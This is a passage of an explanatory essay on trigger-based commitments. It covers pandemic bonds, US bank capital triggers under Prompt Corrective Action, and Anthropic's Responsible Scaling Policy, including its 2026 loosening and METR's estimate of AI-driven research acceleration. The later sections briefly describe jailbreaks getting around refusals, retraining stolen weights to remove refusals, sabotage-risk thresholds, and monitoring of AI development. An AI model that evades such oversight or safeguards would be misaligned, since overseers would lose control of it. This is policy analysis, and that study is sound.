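Critics, among them Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, had argued since the Congo outbreak that the triggers defeated the bonds' purpose, because money does the most good when an outbreak is small and the bonds could pay only once it was large. The timing of the COVID-19 payout supported their argument. When the last condition was met, the poorest countries had 4,653 reported cases, 0.62% of the world's total, according to a later World Bank (2020) brief. Artemis reported that they had 35,195 by 24 April, before the money had reached them.

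The low figure for March points to another weakness, which is that case counts depend on testing. Austin had rejected them for that reason. The countries the bonds were meant to help could test the fewest people, so if a disease spread mainly there, the count could lag far behind the outbreak.

The Bank said in its defence that the bonds were designed for large outbreaks that crossed borders, and that the cash window existed for smaller ones. Congo did get money from that window and could also borrow from the rest of the Bank. The bonds didn't malfunction in Congo, since they followed their terms, but it is still open to question whether an outbreak that has killed 2,000 people in one country should count as small.

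The Bank did better on cost than its critics expected. The payout exceeded all the public money put into the facility, as Meenan notes in *The future of pandemic financing*, written for the Centre for Disaster Protection. That depended on a pandemic arriving in the last months of a three-year contract. But if the bonds had expired unpaid, they would not necessarily have been a bad purchase, just as home insurance is not wasted if the house never burns down. The fairer test is whether the same money would have bought donors more protection in a fund that paid out sooner, and one payout is not enough evidence to judge that.

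### Who loses when the trigger is met

| | Bangladesh, July 2020 | Pandemic bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | River forecast, up to ten days ahead | Cases and deaths already on record |
| Who pays | Donors, from a fund already filled | Investors, after donors have paid the interest |
| Who wrote the trigger | Aid agencies, using flood forecasters' models | The Bank, with reinsurers and AIR Worldwide |
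| Time to payment | 3 days to the first transfers | 17 days to confirmation, six months to the last transfer |
| Mistake the design avoids | Paying too late | Paying without a pandemic |

The difference in speed comes mostly from who loses money when it is released. In Bangladesh nobody lost money when the river forecast reached the trigger level, because donors had already given it, so the agencies could accept a trigger that was sometimes wrong. Bond investors could lose everything they had invested. They would buy only if they could estimate the odds beforehand and be sure that nobody could force a payout simply by declaring a pandemic. This pushed the designers towards objective counts, an outside body to check them and a twelve-week wait. Donors could have had a looser trigger only by paying even higher interest.

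The Bank might have tied the bonds to a WHO declaration of an international emergency. Congo would then have qualified in July 2019, and the COVID-19 money could have started to move on 30 January 2020, two months earlier than it did. But such a declaration rests on a committee's judgement, which investors might have disputed, as critics did over swine flu. A mixed design could have paid a small first slice on the declaration and the rest on the counts, much as the UN's flood plans release money for preparation on a weaker signal than they require for cash payments.

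The facility closed in April 2021, and the Bank did not issue a second round of bonds. Forecast-based funding has kept growing, and Christian and colleagues write that by 2024 it was a cornerstone of the work of WFP, the UN's humanitarian coordination office and the Food and Agriculture Organization. The sums are still modest. WFP sent out a total of about $1.2 million in cash in Bangladesh in July 2020, and the Centre for Disaster Protection estimated in the early 2020s that money arranged in advance made up only a few per cent of international crisis funding. The IFRC's *Pilot phase Review* (2025), which covers its simplified protocols, found that they do not bring in enough money to prepare for the more extreme events. It lists false activations as a financial risk, along with rising demand from national societies while donors are changing their priorities.

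## Bank supervision and the capital ratios that oblige a regulator to act

The World Bank's investors feared a payout on too little evidence, whereas American bank supervisors tended to wait too long. The supervisors could step in at a failing bank whenever they judged it right, but closing a bank wipes out its shareholders and angers its customers immediately, while a bank left open might recover. Supervisors use the term "forbearance" for letting a bank that is short of money stay open in the hope that it recovers.

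Suppose a bank has lent out 100 units, of which 92 came from depositors and 8 from its owners. The 8 is its capital, which absorbs losses first. Further losses fall on depositors, whom the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays, generally up to $250,000 each, from a fund that banks pay into. Owners with almost no capital left have little to lose from a reckless loan, because they keep the bank if the loan pays off and the fund bears most of the loss if it fails. Forbearance, in which the regulator delays acting, gives them time to make such loans. It also creates the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described, because bankers who expect forbearance have less reason to be careful beforehand.

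In the 1980s, hundreds of savings and loan associations, which took deposits and made mortgages, failed at great public expense, and critics blamed regulators for acting late and weakly. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, also studied a random sample of 72 commercial banks that were struggling to meet the capital minimum at the start of 1988, 24 for each of the three federal regulators. It reported in 1991 that regulators did not always use their most forceful powers. That December, Congress passed a law that ties predetermined actions to a bank's capital, a system called Prompt Corrective Action.

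### Five categories

Regulators sort banks by several ratios. Three divide capital by the bank's assets weighted by risk, so a business loan counts for more than a government bond. The strictest of the three counts only common equity as capital, and the broadest also counts some long-term debt. The leverage ratio divides capital by all assets, unweighted. The table gives the thresholds in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Capital measures and capital category definitions* as of June 2026, with the main steps that the U.S. Code's *Banks and Banking* attaches to them.

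| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity | Leverage | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% | 8% | 6.5% | 5% | Only a ban on dividends that would leave the bank undercapitalised |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% | 6% | 4.5% | 4% | The same ban, and limits on deposits bought through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | below 8% | below 6% | below 4.5% | below 4% | A plan to restore capital, generally within 45 days; no growth, takeovers or new branches without an accepted plan |
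| Significantly undercapitalised | below 6% | below 4% | below 3% | below 3% | At least one harsher step, such as a forced sale of shares, a merger or the dismissal of directors; no executive bonuses without approval |
| Critically undercapitalised | – | – | – | – | Closure, generally within 90 days |

A bank must pass every test to stay in the top two categories. The last category depends instead on tangible equity, roughly the owners' money minus assets such as goodwill, and a bank falls into it when that equity is 2% of total assets or less.

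Within 90 days of a bank becoming critically undercapitalised, its regulator must appoint a receiver to take it over or a conservator to run it, unless the regulator documents why some other action would cost the deposit insurance fund less in the long run and the FDIC agrees. This exemption lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator makes the case again. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised on average over the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it entered the category, the regulator must close it. The only exception is for a bank that has positive net worth, is following its capital restoration plan, has sound earnings and is reducing its share of bad loans, and the heads of the regulator and the FDIC must both certify that it is viable.

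The White House's reopening criteria let local officials adapt the rule as they liked. An exception to the bank capital rule needs written reasons, an expiry date and the agreement of the FDIC, whose insurance fund pays if the bank fails. That agreement is a weaker check at the many state banks that the FDIC supervises itself.

### What happened to the banks that crossed the line

The law was not severely tested in its early years. Bank failures fell from 180 in 1992 to 4 in 2004, mostly because the economy was growing. In 2007, GAO found that regulators generally followed the rules, but it warned that capital was a lagging indicator.

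More than 300 banks failed between 2007 and 2010, at a cost to the deposit insurance fund of almost $60 billion. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) traced the 569 banks that fell into the bottom three capital categories between January 2006 and September 2010. By the end of that period, 270 had failed and 223 were still short of capital or on the FDIC's list of problem banks. Another 46 had dissolved, often by merging into a stronger bank, at little or no cost to the fund. Only 30 were open and in reasonable health. Another 25 banks failed without first falling into any of the three categories.

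All 270 failures cost the fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% at the 25 banks that had bypassed the process. After adjusting for the banks' condition before they failed, GAO estimated that the process reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

That is a poor result for a law meant to protect the fund, but it doesn't test the law as a whole. Both groups of banks operated under the law, so the comparison cannot show what losses would have been without it. It also leaves out any bank that raised capital early to avoid the categories, and the 46 that went quietly. Comparing losses before and after 1991 would not settle the matter either, because the crash of 2008 was a different shock. The regulators told GAO that they had never designed the process for such a steep decline.

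The lead time was too short. Nearly half of the 270 banks failed after two or fewer quarters in the bottom categories. A bank generally has 45 days to write its capital plan and the regulator has 60 days to judge it, so writing and judging the plan could alone take 105 of the roughly 180 days available. Of these banks, 108 skipped the first step and entered the process as significantly or critically undercapitalised.

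### When the bank reads its own gauge

Capital lags because a loan can go bad long before its loss appears in the accounts. Take a bank with $1,000 million in assets and $60 million in capital, a leverage ratio of 6%. Borrowers stop paying on $100 million of its loans, and the bank will eventually lose $40 million of that. If it records the whole loss now, it has $20 million of capital against $960 million of assets, or 2.1%, just above the level for closure. If its managers decide that most borrowers will recover and record a loss of only $10 million, the ratio is 5.05%, so the bank is still well capitalised on that measure and no regulator has to act.

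The managers may overvalue a bad loan without lying, because its value is a matter of judgement and they have strong reasons to be optimistic. If they admit the loss, they give up growth, bonuses and perhaps their jobs, but they lose nothing by waiting if the borrowers recover. The temptation to wait is greatest when the bank is close to a capital threshold, which is also when an accurate valuation matters most.

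The same conflict arises whenever the party that a trigger would constrain also takes the measurement, as when AI developers test their own models under policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, written in 2023 and loosened in 2026. Without falsifying anything, that party can stay under the threshold by delaying the measurement, choosing the more favorable of two defensible methods, or dismissing a bad result as a fault in the test. An outsider who sees only the final figure cannot tell whether it reflects actual safety or the tester's favorable choices.

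A trigger of this kind needs to be checked by someone who can see the underlying records and has nothing to lose if the trigger is met. For banks, examiners do this. Between inspections, regulators rely largely on the quarterly reports that banks file about themselves, but examiners also visit, review the loans, and score each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity (how easily it can find cash) and sensitivity to markets. The weakness is that a bad score on anything but capital allows the regulator to act but does not require it to.

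GAO's figures show that bank supervisors had early warnings and full discretion to act on them, and that for many banks they waited. Regulators had put 82.5% of the 252 failed banks GAO checked on a watch list within two years of their failure, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Yet of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had received no enforcement action, formal or informal, until the last 180 days, and more than a quarter had received none until the last 90. Later in the crisis those shares fell to about 22% and 8%, so supervisors did learn, at some cost to the deposit insurance fund.

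### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. Its parent group tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and had about $212 billion in assets when it failed, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review. Most of the deposits were above the insurance limit, and the bank had put most of the new money into long-term bonds while interest rates were very low.

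When rates rose in 2022, those bonds lost value. A ten-year bond bought for 100 when new bonds paid 1.5% is worth about 80 once new bonds pay 4%. A bank that holds the bond until it matures still gets its 100 back, so the rules let banks like this one leave such losses out of their capital ratios. But if depositors want their money before then, the bank has to sell at 80. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) adds that managers ignored early signs of this risk and removed the bank's hedges against it.

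Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day, according to the American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed*. That was a fifth of the group's assets. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March 2023. The Virginia Bankers Association, a bank lobby group, pointed out that the bank was well capitalised "even at the end". The association was defending looser capital rules for mid-sized banks, but the same fact equally supports the case against relying on capital. Prompt Corrective Action never started, and because it begins with a 45-day plan, it would have been too slow for a one-day run anyway.

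This fault differed from the overly optimistic valuation of bad loans. The bank could report its ratios exactly as the rules required and still be in danger, because the trigger was tied to the wrong proxy. GAO had described such banks in 2011. The 25 that bypassed the categories seemed to have had more capital than the others, but less stable funding and fewer assets they could sell quickly.

Supervisors had also seen some of the danger. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* records that a Federal Reserve committee discussed unrealised losses on securities in September and October 2022. Staff had placed Silicon Valley Bank's parent in the group that received the least intensive examination for its tier. They then spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement action, and the bank failed before they delivered it, according to *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon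 Valley Bank*, bankregblog's commentary on the review.

The Federal Reserve was reviewing its own work, so its findings call for some caution. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) explains that staff who had not supervised the bank wrote the review in under seven weeks, with the benefit of hindsight. Even so, the Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that its supervisors had not grasped how vulnerable the bank was and had done too little about the problems they did find. It also concluded that the bank's managers had failed to manage its risks, and it blamed a looser approach to regulation and supervision in the preceding years. The American Action Forum, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, disputes that last finding and points to inflation and the Federal Reserve's own rate rises.

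Kupiec (2023), in testimony to the Senate, accused the Federal Reserve of a "lack of zeal" in using Prompt Corrective Action and saw no sign that the FDIC had pushed back. The rules let a regulator treat a bank as one capital category lower if it finds, after notice and a hearing, that the bank is unsafe, or if the bank has left a poor examination score uncorrected. For Silicon Valley Bank, one category down would have meant "adequately capitalised", which brings no compulsory plan. The regulator could then have imposed some restrictions, but would not have been obliged to.

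### Why keep a trigger that comes late

The best argument for the capital trigger is that it sets a known point at which a regulator must stop waiting. Without it, a regulator can always find a reason to give an insolvent bank another quarter. Regulators told GAO that the law helps state officials close banks despite heavy pressure to forbear, and gives them a procedure to follow when nobody in the office has closed a bank for years. FDIC staff said that 90 days' notice lets buyers inspect the failing bank and bid more for it. They also said that banks hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds, which is the kind of early response a binding rule is meant to produce.

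These are the views of the people who run the system, and GAO's loss figures do little to support them. Still, stopping a weak bank from growing limits what its owners can gamble with, even if it comes too late to save the bank. The floor may be weaker for the largest banks. GAO left 13 institutions out of its count because they had received other assistance, in some cases because regulators feared the wider effects of letting them fail. Some officials also said that big banks were more likely than small ones to get help or extra time.

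A mandatory rule can also do harm. Investors may refuse to put money into a bank that the government could soon close. One industry group complained that the rule makes banks rebuild their capital in a slump, when they need to draw on it.

### Faster indicators

In early 2008, bad loans made up 4.5% of assets at banks that later failed, against 1.25% at comparable banks. Most of the failures were at least a year away. GAO combined capital with measures of bad loans, earnings, liquidity and unstable funding in one statistical model. For banks that failed without entering the process, the estimated chance of failure within a year averaged about 20%, compared with 3% for healthy banks.

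A regulator who acted on every bank with a 20% risk of failure would act unnecessarily four times out of five. Under the cost-loss rule, this can still be worthwhile. If a failure costs the deposit insurance fund 28% of the bank's assets and early action averts half of that loss, acting is worthwhile as long as it costs less than 0.2 × 0.5 × 28%, or 2.8% of assets, which is $8.4 million for a bank with $300 million in assets. An extra inspection or a temporary ban on dividends would probably cost less than that, but a forced sale might not.

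GAO recommended that regulators consider triggers beyond capital, and 23 of the 29 specialists it surveyed wanted the system changed. A trigger based on the quality of a bank's assets had the most support. The FDIC worried about unintended consequences. The concern had some basis, because regulators in the 1990s had tried to measure how concentrated a bank's lending was and could not make the measure reliable enough. The 1991 law had also called for numerical standards on asset quality and earnings, but Congress gave regulators wide flexibility over them in 1994. GAO judged that this left regulators with about as much discretion as they had before the 1991 law.

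The three regulators discussed non-capital triggers in January 2013 and set up a working group. That year they raised the capital thresholds, increasing the Tier 1 minimum for a well capitalised bank from 6% to 8% and adding the common equity test. By June 2015 they were still weighing the other options, but GAO marked its recommendation as implemented because they had considered new triggers, and it had asked them only to "consider" them.

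More than three years after Silicon Valley Bank failed, a bank's category still depends on capital alone. The rules in force in mid-2026, both for state banks under the Federal Reserve and for national banks under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Capital measures and capital categories*, contain no threshold for liquidity, uninsured deposits or unrealised losses on bonds. If those losses counted in full, a rise in interest rates could push many banks towards the lower categories, even though the losses disappear if the banks hold the bonds to maturity. Kupiec noted that the Federal Reserve itself had about $1 trillion of such losses. An earlier trigger could therefore start with something milder than the steps for a capital shortage, such as an inspection within a fixed number of days. GAO had long urged a similar "tripwire" system, with set responses to problems in a bank's assets or earnings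 before they reduced its capital.

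## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, written in 2023 and loosened in 2026

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, also uses GAO's word "tripwire" for the trigger in an if-then commitment. In 2023 he worked out the idea of these commitments with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, and they pitched it to AI companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted it that September as its Responsible Scaling Policy. It was the first company to publish such a safety framework, and eleven others have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

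Karnofsky explained the idea in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. The commitment depends on the developer's promise to delay a model until its safeguards are ready. A care home can't delay a flood while it looks for buses, but an AI developer creates the hazard itself and can stop. In principle, it can always give itself more lead time, but each week of delay costs money and may let rivals catch up.

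### From tripwire to delay

Karnofsky's worked example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, allowing many more people to make them. The tripwire is the ability to guide a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. If a model has that ability, the developer may offer it only in ways that reliably prevent even determined users from getting such advice. The developer must also store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

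Neither safeguard is enough without the other. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often get around this with unusual prompts, known as jailbreaks. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing. A developer that can't provide both safeguards should not release the model or even keep it, so it would probably have to pause development once tests showed a model getting close to the tripwire.

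Part of the commitment's appeal was political, because people who expect models to need stronger safeguards within a year can support it, and so can sceptics who think a company will never have to do more than run the tests. It also gives a company a reason to start work on safeguards before any model needs them.

### Tests that can only clear a model

The tripwire is an ability of the model, which testers can only estimate. The ideal experiment would give novices basic equipment and the model, tell them to make a real weapon, and compare them with a group working without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky lists substitutes. Researchers can ask volunteers to do the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless organism. They can also have a human expert stand in for a future model over a chat service and note where the novices need help. The most common and cheapest method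 is to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology.

Testers choose such questions because answering them is much easier than guiding somebody through the whole job. Researchers call these tests limit evaluations. A model that fails the easy task almost certainly can't do the hard one, so the developer can release it without extra safeguards. A pass is much weaker evidence that the model can do the hard task. Suppose that 10 of every 100 new models have the dangerous ability and all 10 pass, but so do 36 of the 90 that lack it. Then every model that fails lacks the ability, while a model that passes has a 10 in 46 chance of having it, or about 22%.

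Testing can also go wrong. A tester with too little time or skill may miss what the model could do with better prompts or more tools, and a model may pass only because it memorised similar questions during training. Karnofsky proposes leaving a buffer, so that the developer acts when tests suggest the tripwire is near, without waiting for proof.

### A way out

METR saw in 2023 that cautious developers might slow down while careless ones carried on, so it suggested an escape clause. A developer could continue if it believed that the risks from other companies' models were unacceptably high and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. This admission would be embarrassing, but the clause didn't require an outsider's consent,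 as the exception in American bank law does.

As Williams and Freund describe in a footnote, Anthropic widened its own clause. The 2023 version applied in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. From the second version, in October 2024, the clause applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then press the US government to act. An ordinary competitor with lax safeguards could now release Anthropic from its promise to pause.

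### ASL-3 and the grey zone

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of American laboratories. ASL-3 required the company to make it unlikely that criminals and other non-state attackers could steal a model's weights, and to take strong measures against misuse. Anthropic activated these protections in May 2025 as a precaution. It had not shown that any model could guide a novice through making a weapon, but it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low.

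Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, which he credits with strengthening defences against jailbreaks. The main defence was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations for dangerous content. Installing them took work across the whole company. Engineers had to keep them cheap to run, other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and the partner companies that also offered Claude had to follow the same rules. Karnofsky thinks many of these people would have put other work first without something like the policy, but he is not sure the result was worth all the effort.

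The results for security were more mixed. Some staff thought ASL-3 required protecting the weights even from skilled employees with authorised access, while others thought it did not cover such insiders. Much of the work went into limiting how fast data could leave the company's systems, and Karnofsky worries that routine security suffered as a result. It seems that a vague description of the action can cause as much trouble as a vague trigger.

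Nine months after the activation, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite an effort that included a well-funded randomised trial. He calls this the grey zone, where a company can no longer show that a risk is low but also can't show that it is high. Limit evaluations make this almost unavoidable, because a model that passes one can no longer be presumed safe but hasn't been proven dangerous.

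Under the cost-loss rule, even a grey-zone risk, such as a 22% chance of contributing to a catastrophe, would justify expensive safeguards. But it probably wouldn't persuade competitors to stop or legislators to step in, and METR's escape clause depended on a developer in trouble being able to tell the world that the danger was immediate. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to expect one clear line that would be crossed early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough to win over governments.

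### Why the next level stalled

The levels above ASL-3 were harder to meet. Staff generally understood them to require protecting model weights from thieves backed by a state. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have that security ready in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. The think tank RAND, whose scale of security levels many AI companies use, describes the top level of that scale as impossible at present.

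The impossible target did not produce urgent work, according to Karnofsky. Staff could gamble on long shots, or improve security gradually and hope that the thresholds were far off. The target also put pressure on the people who assessed the risk, because if they declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would require Anthropic to slow down or stop alone, which would badly hurt the company. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the dangerous capabilities, although he does not think anyone made an unreasonable call. Bank managers face the same temptation when their bank's capital is close to a threshold.

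### Version 3.0

Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) drops that commitment and separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

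| Capability threshold | What Anthropic promises alone | What it recommends for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep the ASL-3 protections or improve on them | A strong argument that users and thieves will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert teams to make new and far worse ones | Apply ASL-3 protections to more uses; advise policymakers | The same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security near RAND's level 4 |
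| Opportunities for AI systems with wide access to commit sabotage | Report on capabilities, monitoring and overall risk | A strong argument that the systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up research | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, regular tests of the models' behaviour | Probably level 4 security, controls on insiders up to the chief executive, and strong evidence that models lack dangerous goals |

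RAND's level 4 is meant to stop theft by states. The old policy committed Anthropic itself to that kind of security, and Williams and Freund consider the change a weakening. The existing ASL-3 protections stayed. Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks without explaining why, and it no longer sets out safeguards two levels ahead.

The whole policy now works the way its escape clause, formerly a footnote, did. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if competitors were lax, but it now starts from looser ones and will tighten them if competitors tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards if the cost is comparable.

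Two new documents make up for part of what Anthropic dropped. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals. Anthropic calls them ambitious but achievable and does not treat them as hard commitments. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones that could pose significant extra risk. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because its models add little to the risk that other companies already create, the report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. An outside party must review a report only if it covers a "highly capable" model, which is a very high bar, and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report.

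### Was the promise worth keeping?

Karnofsky led the rewrite and says he had pushed for it for about a year. He never expected if-then commitments to make one company stop while others carried on. He thinks some of Anthropic's competitors would treat a pause as an opportunity, and that in the grey zone outsiders would take it for a false alarm. He also expects Risk Reports to be more honest when a worrying conclusion no longer obliges the company to harm itself. He wanted to make the change early and openly because dropping the promise at the last moment would have shown other companies that they could abandon theirs when it became inconvenient.

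The 2026 rewrite has drawn criticism. Williams and Freund report that some people have lost trust in Anthropic, which had let them believe its promise to pause was binding. A pause would have been a sacrifice for the company, so governments would have had reason to take it seriously. A Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the danger unacceptable and then defends the release is unlikely to have the same effect. Other companies may copy the looser promises without publishing similar reports.

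Williams and Freund initially disliked the new policy but came to view it more favorably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest statement of Anthropic's limits to a promise it would not keep. They still think it could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. They also argue that if acting alone puts a company at too great a disadvantage, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation. Their overall judgment depends on how Anthropic carries out the policy and how other companies respond.

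By Kydland and Prescott's argument, Anthropic's wish to drop its promise is poor evidence against the promise, so it helps to look at what the company had learned since 2023. It had found that tests could leave a model in the grey zone for most of a year. Few people had expected this, and it is a good reason to redesign the thresholds. But METR had foreseen in 2023 that competitors might not slow down, and had suggested the escape clause for that case. Karnofsky himself says that the poor prospects for regulation were not recent news. The grey zone is therefore a stronger reason to rewrite the tests than to drop the pause, though it makes a pause by Anthropic alone less likely to convince anyone.

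Removing the pause also removed most of the lead time. Without it, the lead time depends on how fast the company's own models improve.

### Two years of progress in one

The most disputed trigger concerns the speed of AI progress. If AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, progress could become too fast for safety staff to keep up with. In version 3.0, Anthropic put the threshold at the point where a model "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

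Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In the latest revision that Cotra (a researcher at METR) cited in early November, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), either of two findings meets the threshold. One is that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other, a "dramatic acceleration", has two conditions:

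- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate. "Normal" means both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help.
- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that further acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

The policy gives an example of what doubling the rate of progress means. If computing power for training triples each year, and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as useful, effective computing power grows ninefold in one year and 81-fold in two. A developer doubles the rate of progress if it achieves the 81-fold increase in one year.

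This is much harder than doubling what researchers produce. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to improve by a factor of 27, which would take three years at the old rate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that researchers also need computing power for experiments. If experiments and labour matter equally, the rate at which algorithms improve rises with the square root of labour, so tripling that rate takes nine times as much labour. New ideas also become harder to find, and Cotra roughly estimates that AI must now be multiplying researchers' labour by about ten. She works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic.

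### Anthropic's figures and METR's

In its May review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR (2026) had already found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought too small and too crudely worded to show much about the overall risk.

In its public Risk Report of August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

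METR staff then worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They had access to data on unreleased models, training and computing power, and interviewed about fifteen people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

| Estimate | Speed compared with earlier progress | Basis |
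|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August Risk Report | less than 2 | the company's own assessment |
| Anthropic, September, Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 | the company's own assessment |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | without the newest unreleased models |
| METR, November | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Anthropic's index, with unreleased models |
| METR, all developers' models included | 1.4 | the same kind of index |
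| METR, overall judgement | about 2, perhaps 1.3 or 3 | all its evidence |

The September figure comes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). It is a minimum, so it doesn't contradict METR's 1.9. The later Haiku card is easier to compare. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said its figure was higher than Anthropic's 1.7 because it included new models that Anthropic had not released. The two figures seem to measure nearly the same thing on different data.

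Neither figure quite measures what the policy describes. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate without much help from AI. METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent speed-up look larger than it is. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement in other work.

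The estimate also depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said the estimate may have dropped to 1.4 when it added other developers' models because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

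The causes of the acceleration are less contentious, because the policy only requires it to be plausible that automation plays a substantial part. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. This is close to Cotra's estimate of ten, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence.

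Cotra concludes that Anthropic has probably already crossed the threshold. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, which she quotes, Anthropic wrote only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

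Interpreting the evidence better may not settle the question. If the care home's gauge were this imprecise, a reading of 4 metres could mean a true level anywhere from 2.6 to 6 metres. Anthropic's trigger applies when the company observes *or expects* a doubling, but the policy doesn't set how confident it must be in either case. A rule requiring action at, say, a one-in-three chance of a doubling would have settled most of the argument.

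### What the trigger would set off

If Anthropic decided it had crossed this threshold, its own promises would not require it to stop. It would have to pursue unusual ways to protect its systems from the best-resourced attackers, log all critical AI development, and use AI systems to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour. It would test its models for harmful tendencies. Its internal team would have to become better at finding jailbreaks than outside hackers rewarded for finding them. At least one independent expert would review its Risk Reports on these matters. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans to have taken such steps by the time it reaches the threshold.

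These steps are a small burden compared with halting development, so the cost-loss rule favours taking them on a fairly weak signal. By METR's figures, there is a substantial chance that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, and it would be reasonable to act as if it had. The same chance would be a weaker reason to take the much more burdensome measures recommended to the industry.

The August report is also a small test of Karnofsky's hope that softer consequences would make the company's reports more candid. The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate but left out the doubt in the private version. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". But Anthropic invited METR in and shared much more than METR had expected. It might have been slower to do so if a finding of two had obliged it to stop training.

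The public can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy. METR was there by invitation and, unlike a bank examiner, could not order the company to hand over records.

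### A delay without a trigger

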